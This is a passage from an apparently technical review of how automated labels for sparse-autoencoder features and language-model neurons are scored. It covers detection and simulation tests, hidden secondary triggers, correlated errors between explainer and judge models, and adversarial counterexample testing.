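Other work also casts doubt on the idea that labels can't score much higher than Delphi's. *Multi-shot AutoInterp* hypothesizes that some features look uninterpretable because researchers ask for an explanation in one attempt, with no chance to experiment. *Automated interpretability and feature discovery in language models with agents* reports that its agent improved on one-shot labels for models in the Gemma 2 family. The SPAR agent also experimented but didn't improve on one-shot labels, so the result seems to depend on the agent's design and the scores it tries to raise.

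For the "so far" feature, the problem seems to be the judge's error instead. If the test had equal numbers of activating and inactive passages, Delphi's 97.5% implies that the judge accepted at least 95% of the activating ones. "Thus far" and "to date" were therefore either rare in the test or close enough to "so far" for the judge to accept them. The expert's label includes "so far", so it should cover at least as many activating passages. If it covered all of them, it would score 59% only if the judge also accepted 82% of the inactive passages, and very few passages contain any of the three phrases. The judge must have misapplied the label, perhaps because the description of individual words inside phrases was confusing.

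Another expert label, about grammatical words in nonstandard uses, scored 30.5% on detection. A judge that ignored the label would score about 50%. The much lower score suggests that the judge systematically reversed its answers, although Parkhamchuk and Payne say the label was accurate when they tested it by hand.

The embedding scores fit this explanation too. Embedding scoring needs no judge to interpret instructions or decide between yes and no, and the experts scored within two points of the other two sources. This support is limited because the embedding score tracked people's ratings of labels much less closely than detection did in the tests by Paulo and colleagues (0.32 against 0.59). The similar results for all three sources could mean that the score is barely sensitive to differences in quality.

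Labels don't score lower just because a person wrote them. Paulo and colleagues had a person label 100 features, and the median detection score was 0.74, the same as for Llama's labels. On simulation, the human labels scored higher, at 0.36 against 0.29. The SPAR experts wrote to a different standard, which included edge cases and effects on the output. That probably explains their lower scores better than any lack of skill, and it means that part of the gap isn't due to the judge's ability. The expert's label for the feature that anticipates words about applications scored 55% on detection, against 85.5% for Delphi's description of the input. Detection tests only where a feature is active, so it was the wrong test for that label.

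An understandable feature can also get a low score. Tian and colleagues looked at eight randomly chosen features that reliably activated on newly written lookalike text but had interpretability scores of 0.6 or less, and judged that such features tend to be interpretable. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* points out that a score based on a one-sentence label depends on the quality of the label and the scoring method as well as on how interpretable the feature is, and it proposes measures that don't use a label.

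The study covers 27 features from one layer and uses one model as judge, so it can't show how often each explanation applies. The direction of the result is more reliable, since the experts had the best score on only one feature. The study also doesn't prove that the experts' labels were better. Parkhamchuk and Payne judge them better by the five requirements, but the experts wrote them to meet those requirements.

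### Whether weak activations matter

According to Parkhamchuk and Payne, weaker activations make up more than 98% of all activations and look much noisier than the strongest ones. An expert who describes them has to add qualifications that a judge may find hard to apply. If the weaker activations are mostly noise, these qualifications are a mistake, and a label based on top-activating examples is better.

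There is a good argument for ignoring them. A feature adds its direction to the reconstruction in proportion to its activation, so a weak activation contributes little. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a feature is active 1,000 times, 100 times at a strength of 50 and 900 times at a strength of 2. A label that describes only the strong activations has these values for coverage:

| How the activations are counted | Coverage of a label for the strong ones |
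|---|---|
| Each activation counts equally | 10% |
| Each counts by its strength | 74% |
| Each counts by the square of its strength | 98.6% |

The squared version measures how much of the feature's contribution to the reconstruction the label accounts for, by squared length, and by that standard the label is almost complete. Some weak activations are also likely to be side effects of how a unit compares the model's activations with one fixed direction. Since a model stores more concepts than it has dimensions, a related concept can push the result slightly above zero.

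There is also some reason to expect that many weak activations carry information. In an autoencoder with the sparsity penalty described earlier, every activation adds to the loss, so training should remove weak activations that don't improve the reconstruction. It can't remove them all, because the unit has only a simple rule for deciding when to be active. A small contribution can also matter to a later layer when several features push in the same direction. The two examples from Paulo and colleagues also suggest that weak activations aren't just noise, since one sentence described most of them in both cases. But the researchers chose those examples as illustrations, so they don't show what is typical.

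The choice of label also depends on how the feature will be used. Someone strengthening a feature to change a model's behavior may care mostly about its strong activations, while someone using it to flag text will see every activation above a threshold. Raising the threshold removes the noisy cases, but *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* points out that the detector then misses some real ones. A label for the strong activations is accurate only at the higher threshold, so readers need to know which threshold it assumes.

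Researchers often make this choice implicitly when they select test passages. Paulo and colleagues' version of detection gives the weakest tenth of activations the same weight as the strongest tenth. The usual simulation test mixes top-activating passages with random text, so strong activations get most of the weight. The same label can therefore score differently on the two tests even if the judge makes no mistakes.

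### How long a label should be

A longer label can be both more specific and more complete, because it has room for a second trigger and for the limits of each. It is also harder to read. Parkhamchuk and Payne's 89-word example was technically correct, but they preferred a 14-word summary. Paulo and colleagues believe that shorter labels are generally more useful and plan to include length in their scores, which currently ignore it. They also instruct the explainer not to list possible interpretations. This probably makes the explainer less likely to mention two triggers, although it did so in the label with both buffers and Buffy.

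Earlier work on neurons described the same tradeoff, using logical formulas instead of sentences. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020) found that longer formulas explain neurons' behavior better, and used formulas of up to ten concepts for image recognition. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) argues that explaining some behavior would probably require longer formulas, even though they are harder to read.

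One way to control a label's length is to require each added concept to improve its predictions by a minimum amount. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) uses a search procedure that adds a concept to a neuron's description only if the correlation between predicted and actual activations rises by more than 0.02. For a rare feature whose activations are all equally strong, an otherwise perfect label that misses a share *x* of them has a correlation of about √(1 − *x*). The rule would therefore drop a trigger behind less than about 4% of the activations, since 1 − 0.98² ≈ 0.04, and keep a more common one. Such a rule has an explicit cutoff, unlike a request to be concise, but its results still depend on how the researcher weights strong and weak activations.

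Extra detail in a label isn't always worth reading. *SAGE* (2025), a system that tests and revises labels, examined a Gemma 2 2B feature that Neuronpedia labels as multithreading synchronization, the coordination of programs that run in parallel. SAGE's label adds that the feature responds to locking commands in Python, C++ and Java, and stays inactive on everyday uses of "lock" and on "Sherlock". Readers can use the first detail to predict which code activates the feature, but few would have assumed from the original label that it responds to "Sherlock" or everyday uses of "lock". For another feature, SAGE names a Java error called IllegalArgumentException, then notes a weaker response to "Exception" and to words beginning with "Illegal". That label covers the weak activations while keeping the main description specific.

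### A score that requires both

Detection accuracy averages coverage and correct rejection, so a label can make up for a complete failure on one with a perfect result on the other. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, use a stricter combination. They study autoencoders whose features describe whole stretches of text instead of single tokens, and they limit each label to 30 words. A judge then reads four activating and four inactive passages of 128 tokens. If *r*⁺ is the share of activating passages the judge accepts and *r*⁻ the share of inactive ones it rejects, the score is the harmonic mean

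*I* = 2*r*⁺*r*⁻ / (*r*⁺ + *r*⁻)

and it is zero if either share is zero. The table compares it with detection accuracy, assuming a judge that applies every label correctly:

| Label | Coverage | Inactive passages rejected | Accuracy | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches every passage | 1.00 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Matches no passage | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Misses a trigger behind half of the activations | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
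| Misses a trigger behind a tenth of the activations | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.947 |

The harmonic mean exposes a label that matches everything, but it hardly changes the score of a label that ignores a minor trigger. A little algebra explains why. If *A* is the accuracy and *d* is the difference between the two shares,

*I* = *A* − *d*²/(4*A*)

The penalty grows with the square of the imbalance. A difference of 1 removes the whole score, and a difference of 0.1 removes less than 0.003.

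The formula also treats abstention more harshly than detection accuracy does, since the label "no single pattern" drops from 0.5 to 0.

The harmonic mean doesn't fix the problem of rare features either. The umbrella label from the previous section, which matches 5% of other text, still scores higher than the narrow one, 0.974 to 0.947. F1, which uses precision instead of correct rejection, ranks the narrow label higher. On the million passages in that example, F1 is 0.90 for the narrow label and 0.04 for the umbrella label. However, F1 requires estimating precision on ordinary text, which takes a lot of work.

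With only four activating passages per feature, each label's score is also very coarse. If a minor trigger accounts for a tenth of a feature's activations and the four passages are a random sample of them, there is a 66% chance (0.9⁴) that none of the passages contains the trigger. A label that ignores it would then get a perfect score of 1.

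## How much unrelated activity a high score can conceal

It is natural to take a high detection score as evidence that a feature stands for the one concept its label names. The argument against doing so has four premises:

- A label can ignore a large share of a feature's activations and lose few points.
- A small test may contain none of the activations that the label ignores.
- A test uses text from one corpus, and the feature may respond to something else in another.
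- The explainer and the judge may have the same blind spots.

Each premise is open to an objection, and some of the objections are strong.

### What an ignored trigger costs

Suppose a feature has a main trigger and an unrelated one, and the unrelated one accounts for a share *s* of its activations. The label names only the main trigger and never matches text on which the feature is inactive. On a test with equal numbers of activating and inactive passages, a judge that applies the label correctly accepts a share 1 − *s* of the activating passages and rejects every inactive one. Its accuracy is

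((1 − *s*) + 1) / 2 = 1 − *s*/2

so each percentage point of ignored activity costs half a point. A label that ignores 40% of the activations scores 0.8, and a researcher who keeps every label that scores at least 0.8 will keep it.

Accuracy is the average of coverage and correct rejection, and correct rejection can't exceed 1, so any label with accuracy *A* must have a coverage of at least 2*A* − 1 and can leave at most 2(1 − *A*) of the activations unmatched. That limit is 10% for a score of 0.95, 20% for 0.9, and 52% for 0.74, the median score that Paulo and colleagues found.

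The objection is that this is a worst case. If the judge wrongly accepts 10% of the inactive passages, a score of 0.8 means that it accepted 70% of the activating ones, so an ignored trigger can account for at most 30%. The judge's own mistakes probably explain some of that 30%. A strict cut-off would make the limit small, but with a median score of 0.74, a cut-off of 0.95 would remove more than half of the labels, including accurate ones that the judge had misapplied.

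The limit also covers only activity that the label doesn't match. An umbrella label can match unrelated activity, and then the limit doesn't apply to it. Let *u* be the share of the second trigger's passages that the label matches, and *m* the share of inactive passages it matches. The accuracy becomes

1 − (*s*(1 − *u*) + *m*) / 2

An umbrella label covers both triggers, so *u* is 1, *s* drops out, and the score is 1 − *m*/2. If the label matches 5% of inactive passages, it scores 0.975 whether the second trigger accounts for 1% of the activations or half of them, as in the example of Socrates and Los Angeles. An umbrella label for a feature with ten unrelated triggers of equal size would get the same score, while a label that named only one of the ten would get 0.55.

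Training an explainer to maximize the score would therefore favor the umbrella label whenever *m* is smaller than *s*. An umbrella label is still correct if the feature is active on everything the label covers. Random inactive passages can't settle whether it is, which is the reason for including hard negatives.

### Triggers that never reach the test

The formula 1 − *s*/2 is an average over many possible tests. A single test contains some number *n* of activating passages. If they are a random sample of the feature's activations, each one has a probability of 1 − *s* of coming from the main trigger, so the chance that all of them do is

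(1 − *s*)ⁿ

If the second trigger accounts for 5% of activations and the test uses ten randomly chosen activating passages, the chance that none of them comes from the second trigger is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. A label that ignores the second trigger loses no points for the omission in about 60% of such tests.

| Share of activations from the ignored trigger | Average accuracy | Chance that 10 passages miss it | Chance that 100 passages miss it |
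|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.995 | 90% | 37% |
| 5% | 0.975 | 60% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 0.95 | 35% | under 0.01% |
| 20% | 0.90 | 11% | practically zero |
| 40% | 0.80 | 0.6% | practically zero |

A larger test seems to solve this. A test needs 59 passages for a 95% chance of including a trigger behind 5% of the activations, and 299 for a trigger behind 1%. Paulo and colleagues use 100, spread evenly over ten levels of activation strength, which helps with weak triggers. If the 5% all fall in the weakest tenth of activations, they make up half of that tenth, and the chance that all ten passages drawn from it miss the trigger is 0.5¹⁰, or 0.1%.

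But a test can include the second trigger without anyone noticing it. On average, five of the 100 activating passages would come from the second trigger, the judge would reject them, and the label would score 0.975. Few researchers would investigate a label with that score. To find the trigger, someone has to read the five rejected passages and see what they have in common, because the score alone doesn't show it.

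More passages don't help if the sampling excludes the second trigger. Van der Ben and colleagues draw their ten activating passages from a feature's 100 strongest, so a trigger that never reaches the top 100 can't appear in their sample.

Small tests can miss false matches in the same way. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that is active only on "2000" but has the label "year 2000 and 2001". If the two years appear equally often, the label's precision is 0.5. But if one passage in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random passages in OpenAI's simulation test contains it is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%, so the label would almost always look perfect.

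### One neuron, several apparent meanings

The share *s* depends on the text as well as the feature. Suppose a label names a trigger that causes 90% of a feature's activations on web pages but only 20% on computer code. If the label has no false matches, it scores 0.95 on web pages and 0.6 on code.

An early and extreme case comes from BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 in the model's last layer. Among questions from the website Quora, the top sentences were questions about the meaning of songs. Among Wikipedia passages, they described events and began with a date. Among sentences from novels, they described someone taking an object out of a briefcase, pocket or coat. Anyone who had seen the top sentences from only one of these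 collections could have confidently labeled the neuron with a single concept.

The researchers then checked whether neuron 221 was unusual. Two annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether each set was the top ten for a neuron, the top ten for a random direction in the model's activations, or a random draw.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Sets in which both annotators found a pattern |
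|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 25 | 80% |
| Random directions | 33 | 82% |
| Randomly drawn sentences | 29 | 14% |

Bolukbasi and colleagues counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across four datasets. Random directions produced patterns as often as neurons did, so a pattern in the top sentences was weak evidence that a neuron had a meaning of its own. They trace the effect partly to the way BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences lie close together, so the far end of almost any direction holds a cluster of them. Each dataset occupies its own region, so the cluster changes with the dataset. The annotators also contributed, with the most generous finding 1.6 patterns per direction and the strictest 0.56.

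This result doesn't transfer directly to sparse autoencoders. A BERT neuron has some value for every sentence, so every dataset has ten sentences that activate it most, even if nothing in the dataset resembles what the neuron responds to most strongly. When the researchers compared pairs of datasets, the ranges of the top ten values overlapped only 38% of the time, so some of the apparent meanings came from activations that were weak compared with those in another dataset. An autoencoder unit is exactly zero on nearly all text, so a corpus without its triggers should usually produce no examples instead of misleading ones.

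A varied corpus also reduces the risk. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) studies neurons that make one particular next word more likely, using the Pile, a corpus built from many smaller datasets. The passages that activated each neuron most strongly came from at least two of those datasets, so a consistent pattern among them is stronger evidence. According to the paper, the illusion could still occur for a neuron whose strongest activations all come from one kind of text.

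Which sparse autoencoder features activate also depends on the corpus, though less dramatically. In the large Gemma autoencoder that Paulo and colleagues studied, 15% of units were never active on web text, compared with 1% on the Pile, which is closer to the autoencoder's training text. Since a corpus can lack any text that activates a feature, it can also lack just one of the feature's triggers.

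### Scores that change with the pipeline

Van der Ben and colleagues measured how much scores vary with the corpus, the passages the researcher happens to draw, the model that writes the label, and how that model words it. They compared this variation with the variation between autoencoder designs, which many papers use the scores to study.

Choices such as the corpus and the draw of passages together accounted for more of the variation in every score than the designs did, on both models. On the small Pythia model, the draw of passages alone accounted for 59% of the variation in simulation scores, and the design for less than 7%. On Apertus, a larger model, the corpus accounted for 50% of the variation in detection scores and the design for 11%, its highest share for any score on either model.

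A score can change with the corpus and still be reliable. A feature that responds to programming, for example, might deserve a good score on code and a poor one on Wikipedia. Subject matter is a less plausible explanation for differences between the Pile and C4, which van der Ben and colleagues treat as two collections of general web text. When they picked the ten features with the highest simulation scores on each, the two lists overlapped only 0.68 times as much as chance would predict, so much of the variation is probably sampling noise.

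Average scores don't show how much the scores of individual features vary. On Pythia, mean detection scores stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across the four corpora, while the scores of individual features rose and fell. Simulation scores were the least consistent. When the researchers redrew the passages, two simulation scores for the same feature were no more alike than scores for two different features.

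Comparing labels from different draws of examples doesn't reveal a second trigger either. Automatic measures of similarity between the labels stayed high even when the scores varied a lot. A vague label probably changes less than a specific one when the examples change, so stable wording would be a poor sign that a feature responds to only one concept.

Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the whole procedure on several draws before trusting a score, and reporting the corpus, the number of draws and at least one measure of stability. Repeating it with random activating passages would also expose minor triggers. If a trigger causes 5% of the activations, one draw of ten passages would miss it 60% of the time, while five independent draws would miss it only 8% of the time. The benefit depends on drawing from all the activations, not just the strongest, and on looking at each draw's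 results separately.

The study is limited to one layer in each of two models and between 100 and 267 features per condition, and the researchers call their estimates of the variance shares approximate. These results imply that a single high score is weak evidence about the particular feature it belongs to, but they don't show that high scores usually conceal a second trigger.

### When the writer and the judge make the same mistakes

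Researchers often use the same model, or two similar ones, to write labels and to judge them. If the judge makes the same mistake as the model that wrote a label, it may not detect the error.

Language models tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, whereas random choices among the three wrong options would match a third of the time. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did pairs of accurate models from different companies. A stronger judge model from another company is therefore less independent than it appears.

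Adding more judges helps only up to a point. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. By the standard formula for correlated measurements, the ten judges provide as much information as

10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

independent ones. With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth fewer than five (1/0.21 ≈ 4.8). The errors of the most accurate judges were more strongly correlated still, including those of judges from different providers.

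A different kind of judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares ordinary language models with models such as Jev that choose among set options instead of writing text, and finds that both make many of the same errors when grading work against written criteria. Possible reasons include overly literal reading, shared training and disagreement among the people who provided the correct grades, but the data aren't enough to tell which of these are responsible.

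There is strong reason to doubt that these findings apply to feature labels. Kim and colleagues showed that a judge overrates weaker models when its own answers serve as the answer key, because it marks shared mistakes as correct. In detection, the answer key is the feature's real activations, so a judge that agrees with a wrong label will accept passages on which the feature is inactive and lose points for it. Shared mistakes can't produce a high score unless they also match the feature.

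Judges don't always favor their own work. *AgentHallu* (2026), a benchmark for tracing the errors of AI agents, compares grades from people with grades from a GPT-5-based judge on explanations written by five models. The judge didn't favor GPT-5's explanations. Grading explanations is a different task from predicting activations, but favoritism would be easiest to see in that kind of task.

Habits shared by the labeling model and the judge can still affect the score. Suppose a feature is active on exclamation marks and swear words, and its label is "emphatic language". A judge that learned from text similar to the labeling model's might take the phrase to cover both and score well, while a human reader would expect the feature to be active on "extremely" and "by far". The score would then accurately reflect how well one model can communicate with another, but it would be a poor guide to what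 a person will understand from the label.

An explainer and a judge can also share a weakness. When Huang and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to check which text fitted a label, most of its errors involved spelling, because the model processes tokens and can't directly see their letters. They used a program to check labels about spelling instead. If the explainer and judge both have this weakness, the explainer will rarely write a label about spelling, and the judge will misapply the ones it does write. A vaguer label about meaning could then outscore the correct one.

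Swapping models between the two roles can reveal some of these effects. Here are invented average scores for the labels of two models, A and B:

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Labels from A | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Labels from B | 0.75 | 0.80 |

Labels average 0.825 when the same model writes and judges them, and 0.725 otherwise. Neither model's overall skill can explain the 0.10 gap, because each model writes and judges equally often in both averages. The gap suggests that each model can use information in its own phrasing that the other can't.

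The absence of a gap would be harder to interpret, because both models could still misread a phrase in the same way, and the results on correlated errors suggest that they often would. Swapping models also can't reveal a trigger that is missing from the passages, since every model gets the same ones.

Van der Ben and colleagues ran half of this experiment by replacing Gemini Flash with GPT-4o-mini as the explainer while keeping Gemini Flash as the judge. Features kept fairly similar detection scores, with an intraclass correlation of 0.75 on Pythia and 0.85 on Apertus. This is reassuring about the choice of explainer, but the experiment didn't test the choice of judge. Changing the judge can make a big difference. When Chen ran simulation on natural text, an open model with 8 billion parameters scored 0.194, compared with 0.331 for Jev.

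A judge might also get its score without using the label. Chen trained a small model on Neuronpedia's stored test passages, and a version that never saw labels reached 83% of the score of the version that did. A large general-purpose judge hasn't had that training, so the result is more about how much can be predicted from the passages alone than about how judges work.

### Writing text that should break the label

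These problems all come from testing labels on whatever text a sample happens to contain. Another approach is to write new text for which the label implies a clear prediction, then check whether the feature responds as predicted.

In 2023, Huang and colleagues tested the 300 GPT-2 XL neurons mentioned earlier, all with labels that had a simulation score of at least 0.8. For each label, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted it and put each into a sentence, and the researchers checked whether the neuron was active. This gave the precision of 0.64. To measure coverage, they searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged that half of that text did not fit the label.

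Precision errors often involved words closely related to ones that did activate the neuron. One neuron with a label about color words was active on "violet" and "pink" but not on "magenta". Another, with a label about the word "most", was active in "most people" but not in "the most talented artist". Random text would rarely contain such a pair, and a single score for the label wouldn't show which half of the pair the label got wrong.

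Among these neurons, the harmonic mean of precision and coverage had a correlation of only −0.1 with OpenAI's score. This is limited evidence against the score, because every neuron in the sample had scored at least 0.8, and a narrow range of scores tends to weaken correlations. OpenAI claimed only that labels scoring this high accounted for most of a neuron's top-activating behavior, while Huang and colleagues counted any positive activation. Part of the low coverage therefore reflects weak activations that the original test did not cover.

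The researchers also tested whether the neurons did what their labels implied. They had the model complete a prompt such as "The year after 2023 is", and replaced a neuron's value with the one it takes when the prompt mentions 2000. If that neuron represents the year, the model should now answer 2001. On most of their tasks, neurons chosen by their labels changed the model's answers about as much as randomly chosen ones. Neurons whose activations closely tracked the relevant words had a much larger effect, so the intervention could work. But they found no task in which changing a single neuron was enough, so the result is partly about neurons and not only about their labels.

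*Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) applied a more adversarial version of the approach to autoencoder features. It appears to be a retitled version of the work on reasoning features mentioned earlier. Researchers often look for "reasoning" features by comparing worked solutions with ordinary text and picking the features whose activations differ most. Ma and colleagues took the top 100 from each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, and tried to show that these features responded to something other than reasoning.

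The researchers took the tokens that activated each feature most strongly in the worked solutions and inserted a few of them into ordinary text. Depending on the combination, this raised the activation of between 45% and 90% of the features, including small but statistically significant effects. In the 14 combinations that the main results cover, an average of 44% of features showed a large effect and 26% showed no meaningful effect.

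They then gave Gemini 3 Pro 248 of the features that had resisted the insertions, and it proposed what each one might be detecting. Gemini wrote text that contained the proposed pattern but no reasoning, and rewrote the feature's top reasoning passages in a different style. Text without reasoning was a counterexample if it produced more than half of the feature's highest activation on the original passages. A rewritten passage was a counterexample if the activation stayed below a twentieth of that maximum. Gemini had up to ten rounds to find three counterexamples of each kind.

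None of the 248 features qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to phrases that announce a plan, such as "Let's break down", or to formal openings such as "We are given". In one example, a feature activates on a complaint about a noisy coffee machine that begins like a worked solution.

An invented example shows why sampled text would miss this. Suppose a feature is active only on passages containing a phrase such as "let's break down", which appears in 950 of 1,000 reasoning passages and 20 of 1,000 others. The label "reasoning" matches 950 of the 970 activating passages, or 98%, and rejects 980 of the 1,030 inactive ones, or 95%. Its detection score is about 0.965, and its precision is 95%. A bigger sample from the same sources wouldn't lower the score, because the phrase and the reasoning occur together in that text. Removing the phrase from a reasoning passage would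 deactivate the feature and show that the label is wrong.

A simplified model by Ma and colleagues gives a reason to expect features like this. In the model, reasoning adds two components to the activations: a fixed direction for a recurring phrase, and a varied remainder spread over many directions. With the penalty α‖*c*‖₁, the best solution shrinks every coefficient by α/2 and sets any smaller than that to zero. Suppose that α/2 is 0.2, the phrase has a coefficient of 1, and the remainder has about the same length but is spread over 100 directions, so that a typical coefficient is 0.1. The phrase keeps a coefficient of 0.8, while only about 1% of the remainder's squared length survives. The model assumes an ideal dictionary and leaves out how autoencoders learn one, so it explains why the problem is plausible but doesn't show how common it is.

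The zero out of 248 doesn't estimate precision in the way that a sample does, because a feature could fail after a handful of counterexamples even if they hardly ever occur in ordinary text. Gemini also proposed the patterns, wrote the counterexamples and made the final classification, so these steps could again share blind spots. If it wrongly judged that a rewritten passage preserved the reasoning, its final classification could repeat the mistake. However, the activations came from the network itself, so the counterexamples don't depend only on Gemini's judgment.

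A feature that fails the test may still have a single meaning, such as "phrases that announce a plan." In that case, the test shows that "reasoning" was the wrong concept, not that the feature mixes several.

Constructed text is best at exposing labels that are too broad, because a writer can think of cases that fit the label. It is much worse at finding unrelated triggers, because the writer can't infer them from the label. Huang and colleagues used sentences written from the labels to measure precision, but their evidence of activity outside the labels came from the corpus search. One of the neurons labeled "days of the week" was also active on a sentence about Philadelphia, a city that a writer working from that label would have had no reason to mention.

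## How often well-scored labels describe mixed features

The calculations so far show that a label can score highly even when its feature also responds to something unrelated, but they don't show how often this happens. To find out, a researcher would choose a scoring method and a cut-off, such as 0.8 on detection, and take every feature whose label passes. The hidden-mixture rate is the share of those features that respond to two or more unrelated things.

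The rate depends on how common mixed features are and on how well the cut-off removes them. If a share *p* of all features are mixed, and the cut-off lets through a share *a* of the mixed features and a share *b* of the others, the rate is

*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

Suppose that 30% of features are mixed and that 80% of the others pass the cut-off. If half of the mixed features pass, 21% of the features that pass are mixed. If a tenth of the mixed features pass, the share is 5%. If mixed features pass as often as the others, the share is 30%, the same as without the cut-off.

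Any estimate also requires a fixed level of detail for distinguishing concepts and a minimum share of activations for the second trigger, since a feature that responds to something else once in 10,000 activations hardly counts as mixed. A feature labeled "Socrates or Los Angeles" would count toward the rate even though its label names both triggers, so a careful study would report such features separately.

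No published study seems to report how often labels that pass a given score cut-off describe mixed features. The two closest results, both from earlier sections, start from labels that had already passed a cut-off. Huang and colleagues found that half of the text activating their high-scoring GPT-2 neurons fell outside the label, but they didn't separate unrelated text from near misses, and neurons are probably more mixed than autoencoder units. Tian and colleagues found that 6% of high-scoring autoencoder features stayed inactive on at least half of the lookalike text, which measures gaps in what a feature responds to, not additional triggers.

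### Ratings by people and language models

Several studies estimate something like *p*, the share of all features that are mixed. In *Llama Scope* (2024), GPT-4o read the 20 passages that most strongly activated each of 768 features from six autoencoders on Llama 3.1 8B. It described each feature and rated it from 1 (not comprehensible) to 5 (a clear and consistent pattern). The researchers checked a subset by hand, agreed with the ratings overall, and found that about 10% of the features were not interpretable.

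That 10% probably leaves out most mixed features. A feature with two clear triggers is comprehensible, so it would get a rating between 2 and 5. The researchers didn't distinguish between those ratings by hand because they found them hard to tell apart. They also note that top-activating passages may not represent a feature's weaker activations.

People can make the same mistake as an explainer. For *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), two raters together examined 30 random features from each autoencoder, using the top 20 passages and the feature's approximate effect on the model's output. They set a fairly high bar for calling a feature interpretable, but still expected that they had been overconfident about some polysemantic features, so their percentages of interpretable features include an unknown number of polysemantic ones.

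*FADE* (2025) offers some evidence that scores fall when features are mixed. Of the layers it compares in Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 was the hardest to interpret by automated measures, and an inspection of 50 random features there found them highly polysemantic. In the formula, this suggests that *a* is smaller than *b*. But "highly polysemantic" is a qualitative judgment, and a low average for a layer doesn't show which of its features would pass a cut-off.

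In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) took the 512 most active features from one layer of Pythia-70M and tested which ones help predict whether a movie review is positive. The test gives each feature a synthetic copy that has the same correlations with other features but no connection to the answer, and selects features that are clearly more useful than their copies. It selected 129 features, or 25%, and Enkhbayar describes the rest as noise or spurious correlations. The 25% is the share selected for this one task, but it is easy to mistake for an estimate of how many features are meaningful.

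A feature that responds only to camera equipment could have a clear meaning but be unrelated to sentiment. The selected features may not each have a single meaning. Seven of the ten highest-ranked were active on more than half of the inputs, which would be unusual for a feature with one narrow meaning.

### Counting features or counting activations

The hidden-mixture rate counts every feature equally, although some are active thousands of times as often as others. Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) show in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* that equal weighting can reverse a comparison. They trained autoencoders, and related networks called transcoders, whose units can only be on or off, so a unit has no weak activations that could carry unrelated information. On average, these units had fuzzing scores as good as or better than those of ordinary units.

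When the researchers weighted features by how often they are active, the on-off units often scored worse. Some were active on more than half of all tokens, with no pattern people could identify. Quirke and colleagues suspect that information previously stored in weak activations had moved into these units, and that some mixing may be impossible to remove. Counting each feature equally could therefore give a lower hidden-mixture rate even when a larger share of the network's activity is uninterpretable.

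They also give two examples of labels that fit imperfectly. One feature's label, which included "The verb 'search' or its variants", had perfect detection and fuzzing scores. But one of the feature's activating passages is a list of books, and the feature is inactive on "Search" in the title *God in Search of Man*. Another feature is active inside Python documentation strings at the top seven of its ten levels of strength, and in varied contexts at the lower three. Its label is about special characters and symbols "used for various purposes". The first label is too broad, and the second is an umbrella term for a feature that may be mixed. The examples show that both faults occur, but not how often.

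### Ranking passages by how strongly they activate a feature

Zhang and Wang ran the largest relevant test. They argue that features should not count equally, and introduce a measure called dominance, which is a feature's share of the total activation on a token, averaged over tokens. If three features are active on a token with strengths 6, 3 and 1, their shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Each autoencoder they studied had thousands of features, but the ten most frequently active ones typically accounted for 7.8% of all activation, and in some cases for over 30%. Mislabeling one of these features would distort more of an analysis than mislabeling a rare one.

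They also replace yes-or-no questions with ranking. A random sample may contain no passages that activate a rare feature, as in their example of Socrates and Los Angeles, and it may contain no inactive passages for a feature that is active almost everywhere. Asking the judge to guess activation strength, as in simulation, causes another problem when the scale depends on the maximum. If nearly all of a feature's activations are between 2 and 9 but one reaches 200, a scale from 0 to 10 rounds nearly all of them to 0.

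Their method, Dominance-Aware Monosemanticity Evaluation (DAME), works as follows:

1. Sort an autoencoder's features by dominance, divide them into four equal groups, and sample 20 from each group. Features must be active in at least 80 text sequences to qualify.
2. Show the explainer the 20 sequences that most strongly activate a feature, without the strengths, and ask for a label of at most 15 words.
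3. Divide the remaining sequences into groups with high, middle and low activation. The low group can include sequences on which the feature is inactive.
4. Show the judge the label and one sequence from each group, and ask it to rank the three by activation. Repeat this 20 times.

A feature's score is the share of the 20 questions in which the judge puts all three items in the right order. Three items have six possible orders, so random guessing scores about 16.7% on average. Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, wrote the labels and judged them.

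Across more than 600 autoencoders and 28,000 features, the most dominant quarter of features scored 61.8%, and the rest scored 64.1%. The gap is small, about half a correct ranking per 20 questions. By the usual test, chance alone would be very unlikely to produce it (*p* = 7 × 10⁻⁸), but that test treats the autoencoders as independent, and many of them share a base model. The dominant features scored lower than the others in 65.2% of the autoencoders.

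The gap also varied with the type of autoencoder. It was 5.9 points for BatchTopK and 5.1 for TopK, which both fix the number of active features, and it was slightly reversed for JumpReLU and Gated autoencoders. Zhang and Wang attribute the exceptions to training settings that left too many features active at once. The typical Gated autoencoder had more active features per token than the layer had dimensions, so no feature could account for much of the total.

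The main result held up in several checks:

- Allowing longer labels didn't remove the gap.
- Comparing dominant features with others that were active about equally often left a gap of about 2 points.
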